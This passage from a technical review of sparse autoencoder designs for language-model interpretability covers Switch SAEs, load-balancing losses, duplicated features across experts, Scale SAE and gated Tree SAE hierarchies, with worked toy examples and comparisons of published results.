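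$$E_i(v) = W_i^{\text{dec}}\,\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_i^{\text{enc}}\,v\big), \qquad \hat{x} = p_{i^*}(x)\,E_{i^*}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* that the chosen expert still scores all of its own latents. A Switch sparse autoencoder saves computation only by not running the other experts.

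The router has no separate offset for each expert, so only the direction of $x - b_{\text{router}}$ determines which expert it chooses. The length affects how much probability the router assigns to that expert. The router therefore divides the activation space into wedges that meet at $b_{\text{router}}$, one for each expert.

The multiplier $p_{i^*}$ is there to make the router trainable. Picking the largest probability is a hard switch, and a small change to $W_{\text{router}}$ usually leaves the pick as it was, so the pick itself gives training no gradient. The multiplier does change smoothly. If $v = x - b_{\text{pre}}$ is the shifted input, $e$ is the chosen expert's output and $p$ is its probability, then

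$$\frac{\partial}{\partial p}\,\|v - p\,e\|^2 = -2\,e\cdot(v - p\,e)$$

When the scaled output falls short of the input along the direction of $e$, this derivative is negative and training raises $p$. When it overshoots, training lowers $p$. For an expert whose unscaled output is close to $v$, the derivative is about $-2(1-p)\|v\|^2$, so training pushes the router's probability for that expert towards 1.

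However, this gradient carries information about only the chosen expert, so it doesn't measure how well another expert would have reconstructed the same input. The others gain probability only when the chosen expert loses it.

### One input and three experts

Suppose activations have three coordinates. The first represents "dog", the second represents what separates corgis from other dogs, and the third represents "question". A question about a corgi gives $x = (2,\; 0.5,\; 1)$. Both offsets are zero, each expert has three latents, and $k = 2$.

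| Expert | Router score | Probability | Its latents | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.665 | Dog, corgi, greyhound | Runs, and keeps dog at 3 and corgi at 0.75 |
| B | 1 | 0.245 | Question, "what", "who" | Stays off |
| C | 0 | 0.090 | City, river, country | Stays off |

Expert A's encoder has learned to make its scores 1.5 times larger because the router will shrink them afterwards. Its dog latent scores $1.5 \times 2 = 3$, its corgi latent scores $1.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$, and its greyhound latent, which points the opposite way from corgi, scores −0.75. TopK drops the greyhound latent. The expert outputs $(3,\; 0.75,\; 0)$, and multiplying by 0.665 gives almost exactly $(2,\; 0.5,\; 0)$. The reconstruction captures the corgi but omits the question, giving a squared error of 1.

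A flat dictionary with the same nine latents and $k = 2$ would have kept dog and question, giving an output of $(2,\; 0,\; 1)$ and an error of 0.25. Expert B has the missing latent, but the network never computes that latent's score.

The router learns almost nothing from this mistake. The best multiplier for expert A's output is $e\cdot v / \|e\|^2 = 6.375/9.5625$, or 0.667, and the router already supplies 0.665, so the gradient on $p$ is close to zero even though the reconstruction is missing a whole coordinate. Training can still reduce the error by giving expert A its own question latent, which is one way experts can end up with duplicated features.

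In the example, the dog latent has a value of 3 but adds only 2 to the reconstruction. The same value would add less on an input where the router gives expert A a lower probability. Comparing a latent's strength across inputs therefore requires multiplying its value by the router's probability for its expert.

### Keeping every expert in use

A router trained on reconstruction alone can end up sending most inputs to a few experts. An expert that receives more inputs early on gets more training and reconstructs better, which further raises the probability that the router assigns to it. An expert that never receives inputs gets no training from the reconstruction loss, and all of its latents are dead.

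The obvious penalty would use $f_i$, the fraction of a batch's inputs that go to expert $i$. The sum of the squares, $\sum_i f_i^2$, is smallest when all $N$ experts have equal shares, where it is $1/N$, and largest when one expert takes everything, where it is 1. But $f_i$ is a count of hard choices, and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Fedus and colleagues replace one of the two factors with $P_i$, the average probability that the router gives expert $i$ over the $T$ inputs in the batch:

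$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{balance}} = N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\,P_i, \qquad f_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_x \mathbb{1}\{i^*(x) = i\}, \qquad P_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_x p_i(x)$$

Mudide and colleagues add this loss to the reconstruction error with a weight $\alpha = 3$. Under uniform routing, every $f_i$ and $P_i$ equals $1/N$, so the loss is $N \cdot N \cdot (1/N^2) = 1$. If the router sends every input to the same expert with certainty, that expert's $f_i$ and $P_i$ equal 1 and the rest are 0, so the loss is $N$. With eight experts, the weighted loss is 3 in the first case and 24 in the second.

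The gradient flows through $P_i$ alone, and $f_i$ acts as a fixed weight at each step, as *Routing-Free Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) explains. For one input $x$ and its router score $h_i$ for expert $i$, the derivative works out as

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{balance}}}{\partial h_i(x)} = \frac{N}{T}\; p_i(x)\Big(f_i - \sum_j f_j\,p_j(x)\Big)$$

The sum in the brackets is the average load of the experts, weighted by the router's probabilities for this input. Training lowers the scores of experts with loads above that average and raises the scores of those below it. When all loads are equal, the bracket is zero whatever the probabilities are, so the penalty doesn't stop the router from giving one expert nearly all the probability for an individual input.

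Uniform routing minimizes the loss when $f$ and $P$ agree, but when they differ, the loss can fall below its uniform value of 1, which Fedus and colleagues describe as the minimum. Suppose a router with two experts sends 60% of inputs to expert 1 with a probability of 0.51 and the other 40% to expert 2 with a probability of 0.99. Then $P_1 = 0.31$ and $P_2 = 0.69$, and the loss is about 0.92. The loss can also hide a collapse. If every input goes to the same expert with a probability barely above $1/N$, the loss is barely above 1. The gradient points the right way in both cases, so this matters more for monitoring training than for training itself. The fractions $f_i$ are safer to monitor than the loss.

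*Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) warns that a stronger load-balancing penalty can harm the main task when it conflicts with specialisation. Mudide and colleagues found that the penalty improved their reconstructions, presumably because it kept whole experts from going unused. Their penalty weight of 3 isn't comparable to the 0.01 that Fedus and colleagues used, because the first penalty is added to a squared error and the second to a language model's prediction loss.

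### Width and computation on GPT-2 small

The main experiments use the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer of a language model adds its output, at layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Mudide and colleagues trained for 100,000 steps on batches of 8,192 activations, or about 820 million tokens of web text. They compared the Switch SAE with the TopK SAE and two older designs. A ReLU SAE keeps every positive latent value and relies on a penalty to make most values zero. That penalty also shrinks the values of active latents, so a Gated SAE computes separately whether a latent is active and how strongly.

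Switch sparse autoencoders were compared with a TopK baseline in two ways. In the FLOP-matched comparison, each expert is as large as the whole baseline, so the computation per input stays roughly constant while the total number of latents grows as experts are added. In the width-matched comparison, the experts split the baseline's 24,576 latents among them, so the computation per input shrinks as experts are added.

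| Setting | Experts | Latents per expert | Latents in total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP-matched | 2 | 24,576 | 49,152 | Beats TopK, Gated and ReLU |
| FLOP-matched | 4 | 24,576 | 98,304 | Beats all three, by more |
| FLOP-matched | 8 | 24,576 | 196,608 | Beats all three, by more again |
| Width-matched | 16 | 1,536 | 24,576 | Behind TopK; beats Gated on error and loss recovered |
| Width-matched | 32 | 768 | 24,576 | Behind TopK; beats Gated on loss recovered |
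| Width-matched | 64 | 384 | 24,576 | Behind TopK; beats ReLU on error and loss recovered |
| Width-matched | 128 | 192 | 24,576 | Behind TopK; beats ReLU on loss recovered and, at most sparsity levels, on error |

The FLOP-matched Switch SAEs also learned faster, reaching the TopK baseline's final error in under 20,000 steps, a fifth of the baseline's training. This speed is notable because, with eight experts and balanced routing, each expert receives only about 100 million of the 820 million training tokens. The comparison holds computation fixed but not memory, since eight experts have eight times the baseline's parameters. It shows that, at this layer, extra latents are useful even when each input can reach only an eighth of them.

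The width-matched runs show how much routing hurts performance when it adds no latents. With 16 experts, the shortfall against TopK is small considering that the network does about a sixteenth of the computation. The 128-expert version is close to a limiting case because each expert has only 192 latents. At the densest setting, $k = 128$, an expert keeps two thirds of them on every input it receives, so the TopK step does little selection.

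Switch SAEs did especially well when few latents were active. Mudide and colleagues infer that the latents that matter most for a given input tend to lie in the same expert. Likewise, in the corgi example, expert A holds the dog latent, which contributes most to the reconstruction. Routing makes the reconstruction worse only when the limit on active latents leaves room for one from another theme.

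*Beyond Redundancy* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports a much worse result from the same layer of GPT-2. It compared a Switch SAE with 32 experts of 768 latents each to a TopK SAE with 768 latents in total. The Switch SAE reconstructed no better, despite having 32 times as many latents. In the table, however, a Switch SAE of the same shape does only slightly worse than a TopK SAE with 24,576 latents. A TopK SAE with 768 latents should be far worse than one with 24,576, so at least one of these results is probably untypical of the design. A difference in training set-up seems the likeliest explanation, since Xu and colleagues found in their own ablations that routing to a single expert made training unstable. Their result still suggests that the gains depend on details that neither paper identifies. It doesn't apply directly to the FLOP-matched runs of Mudide and colleagues, whose experts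 were 32 times larger.

### MLP and attention outputs

Mudide and colleagues also trained Switch and TopK SAEs on the residual stream, MLP output and attention output of several GPT-2 layers. The MLP and attention sublayers each add their output to the residual stream. Switch SAEs were nearly as good as TopK SAEs on the residual stream but clearly worse on both sublayer outputs. On the MLP output of layer 2, loss recovered was 0.701 for the Switch SAE and 0.888 for the TopK SAE.

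Part of the contrast between sites is probably due to how loss recovered is scaled. The score's divisor is the increase in the model's loss when the vector is replaced with zeros. Zeroing the residual stream removes everything the model has computed so far, so the divisor is very large and even a mediocre reconstruction scores near 1. Zeroing one MLP output raises the loss much less, so the same loss increase from a reconstruction error lowers the score far more.

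A ratio between two SAEs at the same site avoids this problem because the divisor cancels. At the layer-2 MLP, the Switch SAE leaves 0.299 of the loss unrecovered and the TopK SAE leaves 0.112, so the Switch SAE increases the loss about 2.7 times as much. The layer-8 residual results are therefore not a reliable guide to how Switch SAEs perform on sublayer outputs.

### Interpretability scores

Mudide and colleagues used an automated test to find out whether routing makes latents harder to understand. A language model reads passages on which a latent fires and writes a short explanation of the latent. A language model then uses the explanation to predict which new passages activate the latent. The true-positive rate is the share of activating passages it correctly identifies, and the true-negative rate is the share of non-activating passages it correctly rejects.

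Switch SAE latents were about as interpretable as those of other SAEs. Compared with the TopK baseline, explanations for the width-matched Switch SAEs matched more of the passages that activated a latent (a higher true-positive rate), but also more of the passages that did not (a lower true-negative rate).

Routing could produce this pattern by itself. Suppose expert A has a latent explained as "questions". The latent is off on every question routed to expert B, so each of those passages counts as a false alarm even though the explanation fits. This effect requires fairly common concepts, because a random non-activating passage will seldom contain a rare one. Another possibility is that small experts have to use broader latents. An expert with 384 latents doesn't have room for one for every dog breed, and a broad explanation such as "animals" easily fits passages that activate the latent,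 but also many that don't.

A broad latent is a coarse detector but not a misleading one. A latent that misses inputs because the router sends them to other experts resembles an absorbed latent, because its explanation covers inputs on which it doesn't fire. The two rates alone can't distinguish these cases, but sorting the false alarms by the expert that received each passage would.

### Why an expert is not a parent

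In a Switch SAE, the router's row for expert A only helps to compute a probability, which rescales the vectors from that expert's latents. Unlike an H-SAE parent, the row doesn't add its own vector to the reconstruction, so a latent inside the expert has to supply the dog vector $d$ if the output is to contain it. Although a Switch SAE has two levels, its architecture therefore doesn't support reading the experts as broad categories and their latents as the specific concepts inside them.

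A gated design like H-SAE essentially becomes a Switch SAE if it allows only one active parent, drops the parent's decoder vector, lets the child dictionary keep $k$ latents rather than one, and scales that dictionary's output by the parent's softmax probability. This conversion removes everything that gave the parent a meaning, including the loss term for the parents' own reconstruction.

Limiting each input to one expert matters as much as the missing vector. Broad concepts overlap in text. For example, a question about a corgi concerns both dogs and questions. H-SAE can activate both parents, since 32 of them are active on every input, but a Switch SAE must send the input to a single expert. H-SAE can also leave a parent latent off when it doesn't apply. A Switch SAE has to assign an expert even to inputs that fit no theme, because the router's wedges cover the whole space.

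Load balancing pulls the experts further from natural categories because it pushes them towards equal shares of the inputs, and there is no reason to expect concepts to be equally common. With eight experts, each should receive 12.5% of the inputs. If a quarter of the inputs concern dogs, as in the earlier toy frequencies, the penalty favours splitting dogs between two experts. Corgis, at 5%, would have to share an expert with something else.

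Mixture-of-experts language models also route inputs to experts, and *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) used SAE latents to find out what those experts respond to. For each expert in one layer of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, it took the 20 latents that best predicted when the router would pick that expert. It then grouped all the latents' explanations into about 50 clusters by meaning. Each expert's latents fell into 11.3 clusters on average, compared with one if each expert had a single theme and about 16.6 if latents were assigned at random. The experts therefore had some coherence, but each covered many unrelated subjects.

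Lasy and colleagues name load balancing as one cause, because the penalty forces the router to spread the few subjects in a small batch over all the experts. That argument is weaker for SAEs, which researchers usually train on shuffled activations from many documents. They also argue that features that rarely occur together interfere less when they share an expert. This may carry over better, since a small dictionary with a limit of $k$ active latents faces a similar trade-off.

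There is little direct evidence on what the experts in Switch SAEs specialise in. Xu and colleagues sent 1,500 past-tense verbs through SAEs with different routing rules. When each input went to a single expert, the verbs were spread fairly evenly over the experts, whereas designs that used several experts at once concentrated them in a few. The single-expert router therefore did not sort inputs by that category, but its experts may still specialise in other ways. For example, a router that sorted text by subject would also send "barked" and "voted" to different experts.

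*The Router Already Knows* (Bistras and Johnson, 2026) gave each of the 128 experts in one layer of Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B its own dictionary of 512 latents, and used the language model's frozen router to select which dictionaries to use. The dictionaries explained 0.518 of the variance in the experts' outputs. Reshuffling the pairing of experts and dictionaries for every text lowered this to 0.387. Keeping each expert paired with the same dictionary therefore improved reconstruction, though nobody has tested whether people can interpret the latents. Part of the gain is geometric, because each expert can write to at most a quarter of the model's dimensions. Bistras and Johnson did not train a Switch-style router for comparison, so their result does not show whether a learned partition would do as well.

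Mudide and colleagues examined how latents were divided among experts by plotting the latents' encoder and decoder vectors with t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional vectors onto a plane and tries to keep close neighbours together. Encoder vectors from the same expert form visible clusters. Decoder vectors are more diffuse and less separated by expert. The experts therefore differ more in the inputs they respond to than in the directions they use to reconstruct them.

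The training gradients may explain this. Each step moves an encoder row along the inputs that activate its latent, all of which come from the region of the space routed to that expert. An expert's encoder rows can therefore pick up a shared component that reflects the router more than any concept. A decoder vector instead moves along the remaining reconstruction error, from which the expert's other latents have already removed much of what the inputs have in common. If this is right, clusters in the encoder plot are weak evidence that an expert has a theme, because a router that divided the space arbitrarily would also produce them.

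## Why do experts learn the same features, and what reduces it?

An expert in a Switch SAE can use only its own latents, so it needs its own copy of every feature it reconstructs. In the earlier corgi example, expert A could reconstruct the question only by duplicating expert B's question latent.

A better router can't avoid this duplication in general. A Switch SAE sends each input to a single expert, which needs every feature in that input to reconstruct it fully. Without copies, any two features that occur together must therefore be in the same expert, and so must features linked through a chain of such pairs. Commas occur alongside almost every other feature, which links all the features, so the only arrangement without copies is a single expert that holds everything.

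*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) shows the same effect in networks small enough to inspect. With two features and three experts, the best of three training runs used one expert when only feature 1 was present, another when only feature 2 was present, and the third when both were present. Each feature was therefore handled by two experts. This run had a loss of 0.025, while the other two, which spread the inputs less evenly, had losses of 0.04 and 0.08. The paper's general construction has one expert for every set of $m$ features out of $n$. With $m = 3$ and $n = 10$, that makes 120 experts, 36 of which handle any given feature.

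Copies take up a larger share of the dictionary when experts are small. Suppose that each of $N$ experts has $w$ latents and learns the same $S$ common features. The dictionary then covers $S + (w - S)N$ distinct features, which is $(N-1)S$ fewer than its number of latents. If $S$ is 100 and the dictionary has 24,576 latents in total, copies take up 1,500 latents (6%) with 16 experts and 12,700 (52%) with 128. With eight experts of 24,576 latents each, copies would take up only 700 of 196,608 latents.

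The Switch loss also does not discourage copies. In a flat TopK SAE, two identical latents fire on the same inputs and take up two of the $k$ slots, although one latent with twice the value would give the same output. Copies in different Switch experts never run on the same input, so a copy never takes up an extra slot.

### Counting near-copies

Mudide and colleagues measured duplication by finding each decoder vector's highest cosine similarity to any other vector in the dictionary. They counted a similarity above 0.9 as a near-copy. Between 5% and 10% of the decoder vectors in their Switch SAEs had a near-copy, compared with about zero in TopK SAEs. The share fell as L0 rose. Chance can't explain these pairs, because two random directions in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. The researchers also compared whole experts and found more similarity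 between them than between random blocks of latents from a TopK SAE, which scored about 0.2.

They suspected that duplication was why Switch SAEs reconstruct worse than a TopK SAE of equal width. These counts alone seem too small to explain much of that gap. Even if every near-copy were wasted, the effect would be like removing 10% of a flat SAE's latents, which would probably make reconstruction only slightly worse. But an expert with no room for its own copy of a feature has to leave it out, and counting duplicates doesn't measure the resulting error.

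The threshold may also miss copies whose directions have diverged. If questions mostly occur with dogs in expert A's inputs, its question latent may pick up some of the dog direction, while the copy in another expert picks up something else. If the two copies are $q + ta$ and $q + tb$, where $q$, $a$ and $b$ are unit vectors at right angles to each other, their cosine is $1/(1+t^2)$, which drops below 0.9 once $t$ exceeds a third. So 5% to 10% is better read as a minimum for how much of the dictionary is duplicated.

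### Running several experts at once

Mudide and colleagues listed the use of several experts per input as future work, and Xu and colleagues tried it in a design called Scale SAE. The router computes probabilities $p_i(x)$ as before, but selects the set $T$ of the $e$ experts with the highest ones. A single TopK then chooses among all of their latents:

$$f_i = W_i^{\text{enc}}x, \qquad z_{ij} = \begin{cases} f_{ij} & \text{if } f_{ij} \in \mathrm{TopK}\big(\{f_{lm} : l \in T\}\big) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

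$$\hat{x} = \sum_{i \in T} p_i(x)\, W_i^{\text{dec}} z_i$$

The limit $k$ applies to the chosen experts together, so one expert may supply most of the active latents and another none.

With $e = 2$ and $k = 2$, experts A and B both run on the corgi question $x = (2,\; 0.5,\; 1)$. Their router probabilities are 0.665 and 0.245. Suppose their encoders have learned to offset these probabilities by multiplying scores by 1.5 and 4. The dog latent then scores 3, corgi 0.75 and question 4. TopK keeps dog and question, and the output is close to $(2,\; 0,\; 1)$. The squared error is 0.25, the same as for the flat dictionary and down from 1 with a single expert. Expert A no longer needs a question latent, and if it had one, that latent would compete with expert B's.

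TopK compares the scores before the router's probabilities scale them, so it can select a latent that adds less to the output than one it rejects. If the input also contained 0.2 of the "what" feature, expert B's latent for it would score 0.8 and be chosen over corgi for a third slot, even though it would add only 0.2 to the output and corgi would add 0.5.

The other new part of Scale SAE, which Xu and colleagues call feature scaling, changes the encoder:

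$$\widehat{W}_i^{\text{enc}} = \overline{W}_i + (1 + \omega)\big(W_i^{\text{enc}} - \overline{W}_i\big)$$

Every row of $\overline{W}_i$ is the average of expert $i$'s encoder rows, and $\omega$ is a learned number. The formula enlarges each row's deviation from that average, which the researchers call its "high-frequency" component by analogy with image filters. Suppose two rows share a component of length 1, and their deviations also have length 1 and are perpendicular to that component and to each other. Their cosine is 0.5, and with $\omega = 1$ it falls to 0.2. In training, $\omega$ settled at positive values, which were higher when more experts were active.

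An ordinary encoder could represent the same thing, because training could have learned the matrix $\widehat{W}_i^{\text{enc}}$ directly, so any benefit must come from how training proceeds. A given change to a row's deviation now moves the effective encoder $1 + \omega$ times as far, so latents in the same expert can separate faster. Xu and colleagues also tried a learned matrix in place of the average and got about the same reconstruction error, so the average doesn't seem essential.

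### What the ablations found

Most of the improvement came from moving from one expert to two. Single-expert runs had high error and trained unstably, while runs with two or more did much better and had similar results. Runs with sixteen active experts did worse when few latents could fire. Feature scaling largely fixed this, reducing squared error by an average of 10.9%, and helped in nearly all the other cases.

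Activating a second expert also doubles the number of latents available to each input if the experts stay the same size. Xu and colleagues report 64 experts wherever they give the number for runs of this kind, which would mean 384 available latents with one active expert and 768 with two. The extra latents can't fully explain the gain, though, because there was little further gain beyond two experts, while the number of available latents would have kept growing.

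The duplication counts follow the same pattern. At the 0.9 threshold, Xu and colleagues found many near-copies with one active expert and far fewer with two or more. Latents resembled others in the same expert but not those in different experts. Feature scaling more than halved the share of near-copies at an L0 of 16. In the multi-expert runs, near-copies became rarer as $k$ fell, the opposite of the trend in Mudide and colleagues' Switch SAEs. Neither paper explains the difference. Copies in experts that run together compete for slots, and with a smaller $k$ each wasted slot is a larger share of those available, which would fit the Scale SAE trend.

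Xu and colleagues also measure the fraction of active latents shared by pairs of tokens drawn from 13,500 verb tokens. Feature scaling lowered this overlap by 6.19% on average in multi-expert runs, which they interpret as greater diversity. But single-expert runs already had low overlap, which they attribute to similar verbs activating different copies of the same feature. Low overlap could therefore reflect either diversity or redundancy, so interpreting it requires a separate count of duplicate features.

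Scale SAE still learns some duplicate features. Xu and colleagues examined the word "apples" in a sentence about fruit, for which the router chose eight experts. Two of the most active latents, both in expert 50, responded to Apple the company. They used two of the 32 slots, so a shared TopK doesn't reliably remove copies even when they compete directly. Expert 0 supplied latents for plural nouns, countable nouns, plants and fruits, a fairly mixed set for an expert that is supposed to specialise.

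### The baselines behind 24% and 99%

Xu and colleagues report in their abstract 24% lower reconstruction error and 99% less feature redundancy "compared to existing MoE-SAE methods". The Switch SAE is the only mixture-of-experts (MoE) method among their baselines. The abstract gives no sparsity level or number of active experts for either figure.

In the main comparison, Scale SAE's error was 37%, 42% and 43% below the next-best baseline's at L0 values of 32, 64 and 128. Its lead over the Switch SAE was at least as large, so the 24% can't refer to these denser settings. The advantage grew with L0, and the 24% may be an average that includes sparser settings.

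The 99% reduction presumably comes from comparing single-expert routing with one of the multi-expert versions. If 5% to 10% of latents initially had near-copies, as in the Switch SAEs of Mudide and colleagues, a 99% reduction would leave 0.05% to 0.1%, or roughly 12 to 25 latents out of 24,576. That would be an excellent result for a routed design, but only about as good as a flat TopK SAE.

### Why the two papers disagree about Switch SAEs

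The two papers report opposite results at equal computation. Both teams of researchers used the same layer of GPT-2 small and the same number of training steps, but they fixed the computation at very different levels.

| Comparison | TopK latents | Switch experts × latents | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mudide and colleagues, equal computation | 24,576 | 2, 4 or 8 × 24,576 | Switch reconstructs better |
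| Mudide and colleagues, equal width | 24,576 | 32 × 768 | TopK reconstructs better |
| Xu and colleagues, equal computation | 768 | 32 × 768 | Switch does not beat TopK |

Each expert has 32 latents per dimension of the activation vector in the first comparison, and one per dimension in the last. If 500 features were common to all inputs, they would fill 2% of a large expert and 65% of a small one. So it is quite possible that routing works well with large experts and poorly with small ones.

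This doesn't fully account for Xu and colleagues' result. Even with 500 shared features, 32 experts of 768 latents would cover $500 + 32 \times 268 = 9{,}076$ distinct features, about 12 times as many as the TopK baseline. If all 32 experts learned the baseline's dictionary, the Switch SAE should roughly match the baseline. To do no better than that, the experts must have been almost complete copies of one another or trained badly. Xu and colleagues attribute the result to redundancy, but the near-copy rates that Mudide and colleagues measured are far below complete duplication.

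Mudide and colleagues got a better result from a Switch SAE of the same shape, so expert width can't explain the difference either, and unstable single-expert training is the likelier cause. Batch size could matter too, because each of 32 experts gets only about a thirty-second of the training data. Xu and colleagues' formula for the single-expert router also omits the offset $b_{\text{router}}$. The formula may just be abbreviated, but if their code also omits the offset, the average activation would influence every routing decision.

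The weak TopK baseline also affects the case for Scale SAE. A dictionary of 768 latents in 768 dimensions has no spare directions for superposed features, whereas Scale SAE has 24,576 latents and chooses 768 of them to score on each input, so we should expect it to win. Xu and colleagues don't compare it with a TopK SAE of 24,576 latents, so their results don't show how much accuracy is lost by routing to several experts to save computation. The improvement from one expert to two may also look larger than it would against a well-trained Switch SAE.

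### Shared experts and later routed designs

When Mudide and colleagues first posted the Switch SAE in 2024, readers warned that very common features would end up in every expert, and one reader suggested keeping an expert always on. Mudide agreed that single-expert routing forces redundancy and planned to try the suggestion. Some language models already have always-on experts. The survey *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes how DeepSeekMoE runs a fixed set of shared experts on every token so that the other experts don't each have to relearn common knowledge.

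If 128 SAE experts each learn the same 100 features, moving those features into one shared expert would save 12,700 latents, but the network would have to score 100 more latents per input. H-SAE's top level has a similar effect, because the network scores every parent on every input and a common feature needs only one parent. Neither Mudide et al. nor Xu et al. test a shared expert.

Kurochkin and colleagues changed the encoder inside each expert instead. Their KronSAE computes each latent from a pair of simpler scores, and the latent can fire only if both are positive. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a Switch SAE with this encoder reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary Switch SAE in most configurations and better in some. Each input still reaches only one expert, so training still favors copying common features across experts.

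Bistras and Johnson use the language model's own router to choose between dictionaries. They have not counted duplicate features, but one of their controls gives indirect evidence of how much duplicates hurt. It divides the same total of 65,536 latents among eight large dictionaries instead of 128 small ones, and chooses a dictionary by the expert's rank in the router's choices. A feature common to all the experts' outputs could need 128 copies in the main design but at most eight in the control. The main design still explained more of the variance (0.518 against 0.481) while considering a sixteenth as many latents per token. After 10 million training tokens, the benefit of specialised dictionaries therefore outweighed any harm from the extra copies. Longer training might narrow the gap, since the control's much wider dictionaries may need more data. The result may also apply less well to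 Switch SAEs, whose experts all reconstruct the same kind of vector. In the main design, each dictionary reconstructs the output of a different language-model expert, confined to its own subspace, so there may be fewer common features to copy.

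## How can a gated feature tree be learned during training?

H-SAE gives every parent the same number of children before training starts. Tree SAE, from Cao and colleagues, keeps H-SAE's rule that a child can activate only when its parent is active, but an algorithm can move a child to a different parent during training.

### Layers, parents and the root

A Tree SAE is a single dictionary divided into ordered blocks, which Cao and colleagues call privilege layers and which are unrelated to the language model's layers. The four-layer version divides 24,576 latents into blocks of 1,536, 3,072, 9,216 and 10,752, and the two-layer version into blocks of 6,144 and 18,432. Each latent reads from and writes to the whole activation vector, whereas an H-SAE child works in a space of 4 or 8 dimensions.

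The tree itself is a set of lists of whole numbers, kept apart from the weights. Layer $l$, with $s_l$ latents, has an allocation vector

$$a_l = (a_{l,1},\, \dots,\, a_{l,s_l})$$

in which $a_{l,i}$ is the index of latent $i$'s parent. The parent may be in any earlier layer, so a latent in layer 4 can hang directly from one in layer 1. Latents without a real parent belong to an imaginary root, which is the only member of layer 0. Everything in layer 1 belongs to the root because nothing else comes before it.

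Each layer has its own limit on active latents. To set the limits, Cao and colleagues measured how many latents were active in each block of a nested-prefix SAE with the same block sizes, then rounded the results. At a total L0 of 32, the four layers get 21, 5, 4 and 2, so the first layer has two thirds of the active slots but only 6% of the latents. If every slot is in use, a latent in the last layer fires on about one token in 5,400 on average.

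### A chain with a silent middle

Let $f_i(x)$ be the value that latent $i$ would have in an ordinary SAE. The gate turns it into

$$f_i^*(x) = \begin{cases} f_i(x) & \text{if the parent is the root} \\ f_i(x)\cdot \mathbb{1}\{f^*_{a_{l,i}}(x) > 0\} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The condition uses the parent's gated value $f^*$, which in turn depends on the grandparent's, and so on up to the root.

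Suppose "animal" is the parent of "dog", and "dog" is the parent of "corgi". Suppose also that their three decoder vectors are perpendicular unit vectors, and that an input about a corgi is the sum of all three.

| Values before the gate (animal, dog, corgi) | Values after the gate | Squared error with the gate | Squared error without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 |
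| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 1 |

In the second row, the dog latent is inactive, so the corgi latent is switched off too, even though "animal" is active and the corgi latent's own score is high. This can easily happen when layer 2 has only five slots and the text mentions several other things. If the allocation vector had attached "corgi" directly to "animal", the corgi latent would have stayed on. The third row shows why the gate is recursive. The dog latent's own score is positive, so a gate based only on that score would have left "corgi" on even though its parent was off.

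The reconstruction loss can't repair the second row directly. TopK has set the dog latent to zero and the gate has set the corgi latent to zero, so neither receives a gradient from this input. The gate's on-off step has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so a child's potential usefulness never causes training to raise its parent's score. Of the three latents, only "animal" learns from this input, and its decoder vector moves towards the missing dog and corgi directions.

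As the formula is written, TopK picks the latents first and the gate then removes some of them, so a child with an inactive parent can waste one of its layer's slots. Gating first would give that slot to the next child whose parent is active. Cao and colleagues list the average number of active latents in each layer as a whole number. This fits gating first better, unless the numbers are limits rather than measurements.

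### The same loss as nested prefixes

If $\hat{x}_t$ is what layer $t$ adds to the reconstruction, the main loss of a Tree SAE with $L$ layers is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{recons}}(x) = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \Big\| \sum_{t=1}^{l} \hat{x}_t - x \Big\|^2$$

This is the nested-prefix loss with each prefix ending where a layer ends, at 1,536, 4,608, 13,824 and 24,576 latents. In a three-layer tree with "animal" in layer 1, "dog" in layer 2 and "corgi" in layer 3, the prefix errors are 2, 1 and 0 when all three are active, which add up to a loss of 3. When "dog" is inactive, the errors are 2, 2 and 2, and the loss is 6.

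Tree SAE therefore changes both the structure and the objective, so either change could explain a better result than a flat TopK SAE's. Only a comparison with a nested-prefix SAE that has the same blocks can show what the gate adds, and Cao and colleagues trained such baselines. They chose the loss because, combined with the gate, it should make a parent's decoder vector point partly towards the child's concept. They call this the reconstruction condition.

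The gate and the loss discourage absorption in different cases. If a corgi latent is a child of "dog", the gate rules out the merged code, as in H-SAE. If the corgi latent is attached to the root in a later layer, no gate applies, but the loss still penalizes the absence of the dog direction from the earlier layers. Neither discourages absorption by a corgi latent in layer 1, next to "dog".

Tree SAE weights all its reconstruction terms equally, whereas H-SAE gives its top-level term a tenth of the weight of the full reconstruction. Bussmann and colleagues tested unequal weights in nested-prefix SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. They weighted each term in proportion to the number of latents it adds, which favours the full dictionary. The language model's loss improved to about the level of a flat SAE, but absorption got worse. Equal weights are therefore probably better for Tree SAE if the aim is a clean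 hierarchy, although nobody has repeated the test with parent gates.

### Why a fixed tree leaves children dead

Dead latents are a problem in flat SAEs too. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. To prevent this, they started each latent's encoder row as a copy of its decoder vector and introduced an auxiliary loss that trains the highest-scoring dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. With both measures, only 7% of latents were dead in a 16-million-latent SAE trained on GPT-4.

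In a tree, a child's firing rate can't exceed that of any of its ancestors. The auxiliary loss can raise a child's score but can't open the gate above it. A child that started under the wrong parent would stay dead throughout training, even if its direction would be useful under a different parent.

Cao and colleagues adapt the auxiliary loss by giving each layer its own version:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\,l}_{\text{aux}}(x) = \Big\| \hat{e}_l + \sum_{t=1}^{l} \hat{x}_t - x \Big\|^2$$

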